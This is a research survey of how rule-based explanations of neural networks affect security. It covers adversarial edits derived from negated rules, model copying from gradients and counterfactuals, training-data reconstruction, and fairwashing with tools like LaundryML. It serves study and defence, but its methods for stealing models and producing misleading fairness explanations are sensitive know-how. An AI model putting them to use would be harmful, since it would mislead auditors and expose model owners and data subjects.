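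For f, the explanations are a ∧ b and c. Negating the formula produces the counterexamples:

¬[(a ∧ b) ∨ c] = (¬a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬c)

The extraction methods of Barbiero and colleagues and of Geng and colleagues produce rules of this kind, with AND clauses joined by OR. Anyone with such a rule can negate it in the same way to get a list of combinations of values, each of which takes an input out of the class. To attack a particular input, they choose the combination closest to it and change only the values that differ. If the rule is exact, the changed input is certain to receive a different label.

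Finding all the recipes can take a very long time. Ten reasons with two features each, and no features shared between them, give 2^10, or 1,024, minimal changes, and each further reason of this kind doubles the number. The algorithm in the 2019 paper also has to solve NP-hard problems, for which no fast general method is known. These difficulties do little to protect a rule short enough to read, because the attacker needs only one recipe.

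The team tested the theory on small neural networks trained to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They converted each image to black and white and let only a chosen patch vary, 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6. For the 5, each of the 20 pixels was a complete explanation by itself, because the network classified the image as a 5 as long as that one pixel was black. The only counterexample, which the network classified as a 6, had all 20 pixels white. For the 6, the only counterexample had all 7 pixels black.

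The result fits the theorem exactly, but it is a weak attack. The team chose the patches because they expected those pixels to be crucial, and filling in the gap in a 5 presumably draws the stroke that makes it a 6. A changed decision is an adversarial example only if the new answer is wrong, which can't be determined by logic alone.

Attacks on image classifiers usually change many pixels slightly instead of replacing a few completely. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) extends the theory to these attacks by considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the original. The hitting-set relation still holds. A reason is now a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) points out that if a change that alters the decision exists within that distance, so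 does an adversarial example.

### Why approximate rules lose the guarantee

Suppose a network and the rule extracted from it are

network: (a ∧ b) ∨ c ∨ d

rule: (a ∧ b) ∨ c

and that in all the available data d is 1 only when c is 1 too. The rule then gives the same answer as the network on every input anyone has tried, so its fidelity is 100%. For an input with all four features at 1, the rule recommends changing a and c. The attacker does so, and the network still answers 1 because of d. The edit has created a combination, c = 0 with d = 1, that the data never contained. Much the same happened when Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in their VPN tree and the network's scores did not move.

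Different errors in the rules affect different attacks. A missing reason, like d, defeats an attacker who wants to leave the class, because leaving requires breaking every reason. An attacker who wants to join the class can still use one of the reasons in the rule. A missing condition has the opposite effect. If the network requires c and e together but the rule mentions only c, setting c to 1 may not be enough to join the class, but setting c to 0 still breaks that reason.

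Some extraction methods leave out whole reasons for a decision, and others leave out conditions within a reason. The entropy-based method and Trustee both drop reasons that apply to few inputs, so their rules should help an attacker who wants an input put in a class more than one who wants it kept out. Geng and colleagues' rule for English springers leaves out a condition, since a picture of a cat would be unlikely to be classified as a springer just because it shows a nose, ears and legs.

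With images, the attacker also has to deal with the concept encoder, g. Based on a rule, the attacker may want to remove "brown crown", but has to do this by editing pixels, which may also alter the scores of other concepts.

However, an attacker who can query the network doesn't need a guarantee. The bird classifier has 108 attributes, which form 5,778 pairs. A rule that contains two attributes gives the attacker a promising pair to try first, and a failed attempt uses only one query. Approximate rules are therefore more dangerous in a system that allows unlimited free attempts than in one where a failed attempt alerts somebody.

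### Exact explanations for neural networks

For some image classifiers, researchers can now compute reasons that are provably correct within a small distance of a given image. The basic method holds every pixel fixed, then releases them one by one, each time using verification software to check whether small changes to the released pixels could alter the decision. If they could, the method fixes that pixel again. The pixels still fixed at the end form a minimal reason.

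A digit image has 784 pixels, so this takes 784 queries, each of them potentially slow. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network is smaller and produces a range that always contains the original network's output, so a guarantee for the small network also covers the large one. If the small network is too crude to settle a query, they split some of its merged neurons again. This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from about 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

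Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, release many pixels at once. They can't simply test each pixel separately and release all those that pass, because two pixels may be harmless individually but decisive together. They therefore calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of a whole group. The table compares an earlier method, VERIX+, with FAME followed by a final run of VERIX+, which makes the explanation minimal:

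| Network | VERIX+: pixels | VERIX+: seconds | With FAME: pixels | With FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME gave shorter explanations for three of the four networks and ran faster on all four, though only barely on the first. Boumazouza and colleagues also used it to produce explanations for a deeper network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which exact methods alone could not handle. To their knowledge, these were the first formal explanations for a network that complex.

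These explanations would be of little use to an attacker looking for ideas, because each is a list of a hundred or more pixels and applies to a single picture. The guarantee covers only slight changes, of at most 0.05 in each pixel's value for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. It does not cover a printed photograph held in front of the lens.

The method also requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has those can search for adversarial examples directly. Boumazouza and colleagues use adversarial attacks to speed up their explanations. If an attack succeeds by changing only one pixel, that pixel must belong to every reason, so they can add it without calling the verifier. In a 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a change takes fewer solver calls than finding a reason, so working out the reasons first would slow an attacker down.

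Exact methods can also be used to check faster, approximate ones. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, a popular method that samples variations of an input and produces a rule for that one decision. Its rules were sufficient for 25% of the digit images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For SIS, a competing method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. Where a rule is not sufficient, an attacker can change the decision without touching any of the features it mentions, so guarding only those features would not protect the system.

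### Edits designed from neuron formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did use logical descriptions to attack networks. Their formulas describe single neurons in the layer just before the network's output, not whole decisions. They search for a combination of human-readable concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that is true in the same places where the neuron is strongly active. The measure of success is

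IoU = (places where the neuron is active and the formula is true) ÷ (places where at least one of these holds)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that is never true where the neuron is active scores 0. The search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

The first network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Formulas with a single concept had an average IoU of 0.059, and formulas with up to ten concepts reached 0.099, so even the longer formulas described the neurons rather poorly. Of 128 neurons that the team inspected by hand, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

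Mu and Andreas designed attacks by looking at the weights that connect the neurons to each label. They picked neurons that contributed strongly to a label for what seemed a bad reason, then edited a picture to switch the neuron on or off. One neuron that contributed to "swimming hole" had a formula for water that isn't blue. Coloring the water blue changed the network's answer to "grotto". The same edit also worked on several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests that the fault came from the training pictures. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but this edit didn't work on the other networks.

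Mu and Andreas then attacked a network that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. In one pair, the first sentence was about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second was "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network answered "contradiction". Mentioning a couch had a similar effect in another pair.

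These are individual examples, and the main text gives no overall success rate and no comparison with edits chosen at random. An appendix describes tests that varied the size and position of the pasted images. The igloo worked quite reliably, an edit meant to turn a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable, and pasted images that were too small failed. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating the formulas as proof of what causes a network's decisions.

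The paper's other results suggest that this kind of attack will work best on networks that apply simple rules to complex tasks. In the sentence network, the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). A neuron that a simple formula about words can describe is probably relying on a shortcut, since judging whether one sentence implies another takes more than spotting words. In the scene network, the correlation was positive but weaker, at 0.31.

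In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticise the formulas for covering only a neuron's highest activity. For the scene network, Mu and Andreas had counted a neuron as active only in the 0.5% of places where its activity was highest. The formula doesn't cover an edit that raises the neuron's activity from low to moderate, but such an edit can still affect the decision.

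A program can also find such edits without anyone reading formulas. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) presents one that searches for natural images that cause a mistake when pasted into another picture. It reproduced copy-and-paste attacks from earlier work and found hundreds of other weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier, with no human involved. The attacks it found were still easy to describe in words, which had been the main attraction of starting from a formula.

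### Patches found in a second network

An attacker who can't see inside a network can study a more readable one trained for the same task and hope the two share weaknesses. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) measures how well this works. The paper presents the approach as a method for auditors and regulators with limited access, but an attacker could follow the same steps. The readable network yields image patches, not logic rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about extracted rules.

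The hidden network was a ResNet-50 that decided whether a street scene contained a car, and it was right on 97.5% of test images. The readable network was a BagNet, which was right on 97.0%. A BagNet scores small overlapping squares of the image separately and averages the scores. The squares were 17 by 17 pixels, in images of 100 by 160. Because a BagNet never combines information from distant parts of an image, one can see exactly how much each square contributed to the answer.

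The team's procedure was:

1. Find the squares in the top 1% for "car" evidence in the BagNet.
2. Discard any that actually contain part of a car, using a detailed map of what each pixel shows. Those left over, such as trash cans and curbs, are shortcuts.
3. Copy each shortcut patch to 198 positions in its own picture, one at a time, and run every altered picture through the ResNet-50.

For comparison, they also tried random patches without cars, and damaged versions of the shortcut patches. The table gives the number of positions, out of 198, at which a patch caused a mistake:

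| Patch | BagNet, mean | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 67.42 | 20.59 | 17.00 |
| Random | 10.65 | 11.86 | 7.00 |
| Shortcut, replaced by its average color | 16.84 | 7.98 | 1.67 |
| Shortcut, pixels shuffled | 12.24 | 5.27 | 1.25 |

On the hidden network, the shortcut patches worked at about 10% of positions and random patches at 6%. Knowing the BagNet's weaknesses made an attempt about 1.7 times as likely to succeed, compared with 6.3 times on the BagNet itself. The damaged patches did worse than random ones, so the effect didn't come only from the sharp edges that pasting creates. The share of pictures without cars that the ResNet-50 labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%.

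An attacker could do better than these averages by choosing where to place the patch. The ResNet-50 was most sensitive to patches in the lower part of the picture, particularly on the left, where oncoming cars usually appear, and hardly reacted to patches in the upper part. The readable network used by Rosenzweig and colleagues shared only its task and training data with the ResNet-50. They expect attacks to transfer better from a readable network trained to imitate the hidden one, which would make copying a model a useful step towards attacking it.

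However, having those training data is a considerable advantage that most outside attackers wouldn't have. The attack also can't hide a car from a vehicle, though it can make the vehicle brake for a trash can. Pictures that contained a car were still labelled "car" essentially every time, as expected, because the patches were chosen as evidence for cars.

### Rejecting inputs that contradict themselves

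Defenders can also use logic rules to detect adversarial examples. *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, 2025) includes one such defence, from work with Stefano Melacci and others, which suits networks that predict several properties of the same input. Experts supply rules that connect the properties, such as "every wolf is an animal", and the system rejects an input if the network's predictions violate them. An attacker who raises the score for "wolf" may forget to raise the score for "animal", or may try to raise both and fail.

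Since the predictions are scores between 0 and 1, the system needs a measure of how badly they break a rule. A common choice for "wolf, therefore animal" is

violation = wolf score × (1 − animal score)

With a wolf score of 0.9 and an animal score of 0.95, the violation is 0.045. If an attack produces the same wolf score but an animal score of only 0.2, the violation rises to 0.72, and a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the input. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs.

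The rules in this defence come from human knowledge of the subject. Ciravegna treats extracting rules from a network as a separate approach, for cases where no such knowledge is available. The difference matters because a rule extracted from a faulty network would enforce the fault. A system that checked every answer against "snow and tree, if and only if wolf" would accept "wolf" as the answer for the printed picture of a snowy wood. It would also reject the correct answer if the network recognised a wolf on bare ground.

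Such a check would catch even less in the two-step pipeline of Barbiero and colleagues, because the label from f normally fits the extracted rule even when an attack has corrupted the concepts. To catch such an attack, a check has to compare the concepts with one another, for example by rejecting a bird whose crown is marked as both all black and all brown.

The defence is weakest against an attacker who knows the rules and aims for a consistent set of wrong predictions. That attacker has to raise the animal score along with the wolf score, which may require a larger and more visible edit, but can learn from the rules which scores have to agree. The defence also has nothing to detect when an edit adds real properties, such as when a malware author adds genuine debugging information to a file. Every property the detector reads is then true, and none of them conflict.

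## Do explanations make a hidden model easier to copy?

To copy a hidden model, someone sends it inputs, records its outputs and trains a surrogate model on the pairs. Some people want a free substitute for a commercial service, and others want a model on which they can rehearse attacks. A surrogate can learn from enough ordinary outputs without any explanations, so the question is how much explanations help.

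Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying. They define the added risk as

marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the attack's score, such as the copy's fidelity to the original. A is the attack, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries. The two terms may differ only in e. If a copy reaches 93% fidelity with explanations and 85% without, the leakage is 8 percentage points. But if the attacker with explanations also chose better inputs, part of the 8 points comes from those inputs. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies changed several things at once.

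### Five ways to get an explanation

The same review separates attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation:

1. Target-released: the service returns an explanation with its answer to the attacker's own query.
2. Attacker-derived: the service returns only answers, and the attacker works out an explanation from them.
3. Secondary disclosure: the attacker gets hold of an explanation that the service produced for somebody else.
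4. Privileged access: the attacker uses information from inside the developer's organisation, such as training records.
5. Released global artifact: the developer publishes a description of the whole model, such as a decision tree that approximates a neural network.

Once a developer publishes a set of rules extracted to describe a whole model, anyone can read them without querying the model. The developer can't limit access to the rules, or withdraw them once people have saved them. Interpretable models often serve as surrogates for black boxes, as Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) point out in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If the rules cover every input, they are already a copy of the model, and the quality of that copy depends on their fidelity, meaning how often they match the model's outputs.

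How much the extracted rules help a copier depends on what the copier could do without them. In Barbiero and colleagues' hospital experiment, a decision tree trained directly on the patient records was nearly as accurate as the network, so a copier with similar records would probably gain little from the rules. Someone copying the bird classifier would still need a replacement for the concept encoder, g, but would learn from the rules which attributes it has to recognise.

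A copier with both the published rules and query access could do better than with either alone. For example, the copier could query the model only about patients who satisfy neither the rule for recovery nor the one for non-recovery. Nobody seems to have measured how many queries this would save. The 13 copying studies in the review all use explanations of individual decisions, and none starts from a published description of the whole model.

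### Copying a model made of rules

The most direct evidence on logic rules comes from Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. They tried to protect a model that was itself a set of rules, AND clauses joined by OR, which decided whether to refuse credit. When the model refused an application, the service returned the clause the applicant had matched. Approved applicants received no explanation.

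A clause is worth more to a copier than a label because it gives the answer for every applicant who satisfies it. Suppose the model has eight clauses and each refusal is equally likely to reveal any of them. The expected number of refusals needed to see all eight is

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

After that the copier has the complete model. A copier who received only labels would have to locate every threshold by trial and error.

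In the experiments, the copier knew the distribution of each feature but not how the features were correlated, and could send 2,000 queries. Zhong and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the queries. Usually the most effective was to take a refused application and move one feature just past the limit in the clause, for example by raising income from $5,000 to $5,001. The finished copy refused any applicant who satisfied one of the collected clauses, and otherwise used a decision tree trained on the labels.

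They compared this service with one that returned a narrower clause. If the real clause is "income below $5,000", the second service might return "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" to a young applicant. This is true, since everyone who fits it is refused, but it covers fewer people. The method adds at most three conditions that the applicant meets, chosen so that the narrower clause fits as few training records as possible. It also reuses an old explanation whenever one fits, so that repeated queries reveal less.

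On the two larger datasets, with 10,459 and 1,000 applicants, copies made from narrowed clauses usually matched the model less often than copies made from the full clauses. In some runs, the copier with narrowed clauses did no better than one who received no explanations. The full clauses therefore helped the copier, though their advantage over narrowed clauses was less clear on the third dataset, which had only 480 applicants.

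Narrowing can mislead honest readers. A 20-year-old who reads the narrowed clause may conclude that turning 21 would help, and an auditor checking for age discrimination would find an age condition that the model never uses.

The experiment also favours the copier because the model consisted of the clauses, so they could not be wrong. A copier who built approximate rules into a surrogate would also build in their errors. Zhong and colleagues found similar errors when they converted LIME explanations into rules. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 20% of the applicants whom the model approved satisfied a LIME rule for refusal. Early on, the LIME explanations helped the copier at least as much as narrowed clauses did. After about 1,000 queries, the narrowed clauses were sometimes slightly more useful, because the copier could safely put them into the copy.

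### Gradients

Among the explanations studied in the literature, gradients make a hidden model easiest to copy, and they contain far more numbers than a logic rule does. An image classifier's gradient lists, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers often display it as a heat map over the picture.

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the gradient is the list of weights (w₁, …, w_d), so one gradient query reveals the whole model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to networks with one layer of h ReLU neurons. The gradient of such a network stays the same until a neuron switches on or off, then changes by that neuron's contribution. The algorithm moves along a random line through the input space and finds each switching point by binary search. Subtracting the gradients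 on either side gives the neuron's contribution up to its sign, and the algorithm then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs. The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, whereas copying the network without gradients takes at least on the order of d × h queries.

They also trained surrogates to match the gradients of larger networks, but without such a guarantee. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the network's output. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output queries. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

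Counting queries somewhat overstates the power of gradients, because each reply contains so many numbers. Ten gradients of a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840. The advantage also held without real images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the digit network that was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for a copy made from 10,000 ordinary queries.

A rule such as "snow and tree, therefore wolf" contains no weights or slopes, so we can learn little from these results about what a copier could do with it. But they do show that a service can reveal most of its weights without publishing them.

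### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that the same application would have succeeded with an income $4,000 higher. Counterfactuals are closer to logic rules than gradients are, because each one is a point on the other side of a decision boundary, and a rule's conditions describe where such boundaries lie.

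Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks this way. One network used 11 attributes from US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The copier sent a record, received the prediction and one counterfactual, and trained a surrogate on both. The table gives the fidelity of the copies:

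| What the copier had | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Similar records, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| How common each attribute value is, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | about 93% |
| No knowledge of the data, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Similar records, predictions only | 8,059 | 81% |

Knowing the network's architecture made little difference. Asking for several varied counterfactuals per query improved the copies further, although variety also makes such explanations useful to applicants.

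The last row is a weak baseline. That copy was 76.06% accurate, but about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so giving that answer for everyone would do as well. A better attack without explanations would probably narrow the gap. Aïvodji and colleagues note that counterfactuals help partly because each query then supplies one example of each class, which keeps the common class from dominating. A copier might get some of that benefit without explanations by searching for rare cases.

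### Rebuilding a decision tree exactly

The copies described so far are approximate. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, present an attack that reproduces a decision tree or a random forest on every possible input. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole space of inputs as one region.
2. Send the point at the centre of the region, and request the nearest input in that region with a different decision.
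3. If the service returns one, the differing features mark thresholds in the tree. Split the region there and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. If no such input exists, the decision is the same throughout the region, and the attacker records it.

In one example, the model takes two features, each between 0 and 1. The attacker sends (0.5, 0.5) and receives (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. Another query in the region above 0.4 reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. The attack ends when every region has a single decision.

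A tree with three thresholds on each of ten features can divide the input space into 4¹⁰ cells, and the attack could then need up to 2 × 4¹⁰ − 1 queries, or about 2.1 million, in the worst case. In the experiments, it usually needed far fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack that works only if the service reveals which branch of the tree handled each input.

However, the attack needs an unusually helpful service, one that returns the nearest counterfactual rather than just a near one, and searches only inside a region the attacker chooses. The service must also report reliably when that region contains no counterfactual, because the attacker relies on this to close the region. A bank that suggests how an applicant might qualify does none of these things. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) comment in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely meet the attack's assumption about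 regions.

The attack also doesn't work on most neural networks, because it assumes that every boundary is a threshold on a single feature. But it would matter to a developer who replaces a network with an extracted tree so that a computer can verify the tree.

### When attackers can supply their own explanation

Withholding an explanation gives little protection if an attacker can work out the useful part without it. Magara and colleagues tested this on Autolycus, a copying attack that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published in 2024. Autolycus starts from a few examples, requests an explanation for each, and uses those explanations to choose the next inputs.

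LIME gives Autolycus a ranking of the features that mattered most for the decision. It also divides the range of each numerical feature into bins and reports the bin edges, so an explanation might include "age between 28 and 37". Autolycus changes a highly ranked feature to a value just outside its bin and queries the model with the changed input. SHAP supplies a ranking but no bin edges.

The team tested the two parts separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five kinds of model, including decision trees and logistic regression. They first compared the rankings with a random choice of features. On average, SHAP's ranking changed the copy's fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35) and LIME's by −0.64 points (−2.53 to 1.18). The rankings helped with some models and hurt with others, with no systematic advantage.

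Bin edges added 6.7 points on average and up to 41 points for a model that chooses among 17 crops. But by default, LIME puts the edges at the quartiles of its background data, the values that divide the records into four equal groups. It doesn't use the model to set them, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges were on average 0.7 points better than the service's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the crop model, the attacker needed only one example of each crop to calculate edges that worked as well as the service's.

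They then built Cutpurse, an attack that requests no explanations. It generates varied inputs, searches between pairs of inputs that received different answers, and uses its own bin edges. On data with numerical features, it beat Autolycus by 6.9 points on average, and by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges. A developer who tested only Autolycus would have thought that withholding the edges worked. For one crop model, withholding them lowered Autolycus's fidelity from 80% to 40%, but Cutpurse reached 92%.

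These results have clear limits:

- None of the models was a neural network, and all the data was tabular.
- The attacker received probabilities as well as labels, knew what kind of model to train, and had some genuine examples to start from.
- With examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in another dataset, the service's edges were better than the attacker's by 5.4 points on average.
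- Cutpurse did worse than Autolycus on data made up of categories, and sometimes with a budget of only 100 queries.

The finding about bin edges probably doesn't extend to all extracted rules. When a decision tree is trained to imitate a network, its thresholds are set to separate the network's answers, so a rule such as "byte 49 is 17 or less" contains information about the network. The hospital rules of Barbiero and colleagues are closer to LIME, since the team had divided the measurements into categories before training. Even so, the network determines which conditions appear in those rules, and an attacker could not learn that from the quartiles.

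### What rules can reveal about the training data

Publishing rules may also expose the people whose records were used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on intensive-care patients, confirming that the record was included would reveal that the person had been in intensive care.

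In 2022, Francesca Naretto, Anna Monreale and Fosca Giannotti tested interpretable surrogates of whole models. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the tests showed that such a surrogate can reveal more about which records were in the training data than the original black box does. The exposure depended on how closely the surrogate matched the model and how much it overfitted, or learned quirks of particular records. An auditor who asks for longer, more exact rules may therefore increase the exposure. This is the only study in the review of a released explanation of a whole model, so the result may not hold for every kind of rule.

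Some attackers want to rebuild the training records. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) describes how to do this from a decision tree or rule list by following each training example's path through the model. The result is a probabilistic dataset, in which some entries are certain and others have only a range of possible values.

Suppose a published decision tree has a branch "over 70 and has had a stroke", with a note that 12 training patients reached it. The attacker can write down 12 records with those two entries filled in. If every record has ten yes-or-no entries, knowing two of them reduces the possibilities for each record from 1,024 to 256.

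A rule list reveals less tidy information. It applies its rules in order, so a patient who reached the second rule must not have matched the first. If the first rule was "over 70 and has had a stroke", the patient is 70 or younger, has never had a stroke, or both. This excludes one of the four combinations of age group and stroke history but doesn't determine either entry. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* introduces a more general kind of probabilistic dataset to represent such information.

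Both examples concern models trained directly on the records. Rules extracted from a neural network reveal facts of this kind about the inputs used to extract them, which may well be the training data. Barbiero and colleagues, for instance, build their truth table from real records and count how many each clause covers. A developer can publish the rules without those counts, and most readers would lose little. Using random inputs, as Kodavanti and colleagues do in one of their tests, would avoid revealing such counts of real people, though the network may still have memorised something about them.

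### Which defence covers which path

No single defence covers all five ways of getting an explanation. This table is adapted from the recommendations of Oksuz and colleagues:

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Suitable defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Service returns it | Return less detail, and limit queries per person | Explanations the attacker derives |
| Attacker derives it | Protect the predictions themselves | Copying with many queries |
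| Somebody else's explanation leaks | Restrict, encrypt and delete stored explanations | Explanations that people share willingly |
| Insider access | Limit access to training data and model files | Misuse by those who keep access |
| Developer publishes a global description | Test for leakage before release | Anything discovered after release |

Limiting queries protects a model less than it seems to. The counterfactual attack of Aïvodji and colleagues needs only a few hundred queries, chosen without regard to earlier replies, so they resemble normal use and the copier can spread them over several accounts. The same team points out that a hidden watermark can identify a stolen model only if the thief offers it to the public rather than using it privately.

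Adding noise to explanations has mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues describe one study in which noise made copying with counterfactuals almost no more effective than copying without them, and another in which a small disturbance to image explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A developer therefore has to test the noise against the particular attack it is supposed to stop.

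Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. It is the strongest general protection for the people in the training data, but it isn't designed to stop anyone copying the model. The guarantee extends to explanations that use only the protected model. However, most rule extraction also uses a set of inputs, and if these are real records, they need separate protection.

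## Can a network's faults be kept out of its rules?

Many different rule sets can match the same network about equally well, and a developer who publishes one of them can pick the most flattering. Researchers call this fairwashing when it makes an unfair model look fair. They often measure unfairness by how much more often a model gives one group the favourable answer than another:

gap = | P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0) |

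Suppose a bank's network approves 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. The bank publishes rules that agree with the network except that they refuse 50 of the men it approved and approve 50 of the women it refused. The rules approve 250 men and 250 women, so they show no gap, even though their fidelity to the network is 95%.

### Searching for flattering rules

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for such rules with a program called LaundryML. It labels a group of people with the model's own decisions and looks for the rule list with the lowest score:

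score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × gap + λ × K

Disagreement is the share of people on whom the rules and the model differ, and K is the number of rules. With β at 0, the search favors only short, faithful rules. Raising β gives more weight to a small gap. For example, suppose two lists are equally long, but one has 5% disagreement and a gap of 0.13, while the other has 9% disagreement and a gap of 0.06. The first list scores better at β = 0, but the second scores better at β = 0.5, with 0.075 against 0.09 before the penalty for length (lower is better).

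The program then bans one of the winning list's conditions and searches again, and keeps doing this until it has 50 lists for each setting. From the lists with at most half the model's gap, Aïvodji and colleagues chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's gap | Rules' gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
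| Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The models were random forests, though the search also worked on a neural network trained on the income data. A fidelity of 74.8% is low, but an auditor could hardly reject the rules for that alone, since the hospital rules of Barbiero and colleagues, which were not meant to mislead, reached only 79%.

Explaining away a single complaint is easier still, because the rules have to match only one decision. The team tried this for 2,634 women whom the income model had turned down and for whom the gap among the most similar people in the data was above 0.05. For every woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the model's answer and had no gap among those similar people.

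*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to four datasets and four kinds of model, including neural networks. It fitted rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. The logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness still had fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The credit result is less alarming than it looks, because those models had unfairness gaps of only two or three points.

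An explanation that makes one model look better than it is can also fit other models. In the income data, one such explanation matched a neural network's predictions for 95% of people and those of three other kinds of model for 93% to 95%. A developer could therefore replace the model and keep using the same explanation.

### Rules that leave out race

Rules can hide a model's gap only if they sometimes disagree with the model, because rules that agree with it on everyone in a group have the same gap on that group. But rules with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent which features a model depends on, as the VPN tree did. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that such rules can replace a prohibited feature with an acceptable one that always has the same value in the data.

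They then tested whether such rules change people's minds. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and the task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often chose previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

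Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two wanted features. The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. They also produced three sets of rules to describe it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of these descriptions, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

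| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Description 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Description 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Description 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so one answer moved a percentage by roughly ten points, but that is much too little to explain the difference between 9% and 88%. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

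Six other students used an interactive version that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that auditors should be able to ask for rules about the features that worry them.

### Checks an auditor can make

A developer who chooses the test data can also cheat by picking a sample that makes a biased model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which such a sample still resembled the full data. Auditors can prevent this by choosing the sample themselves.

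However, testing rules on new people does little to expose flattering ones. Aïvodji and colleagues tested their 2021 explanations on people whose records they had not used for fitting. Fidelity and unfairness were usually about the same as before, and only a fraction of the explanations showed a drop large enough to arouse suspicion. A flattering explanation is a fitted model like any other, so it tends to carry over to new people from the same population.

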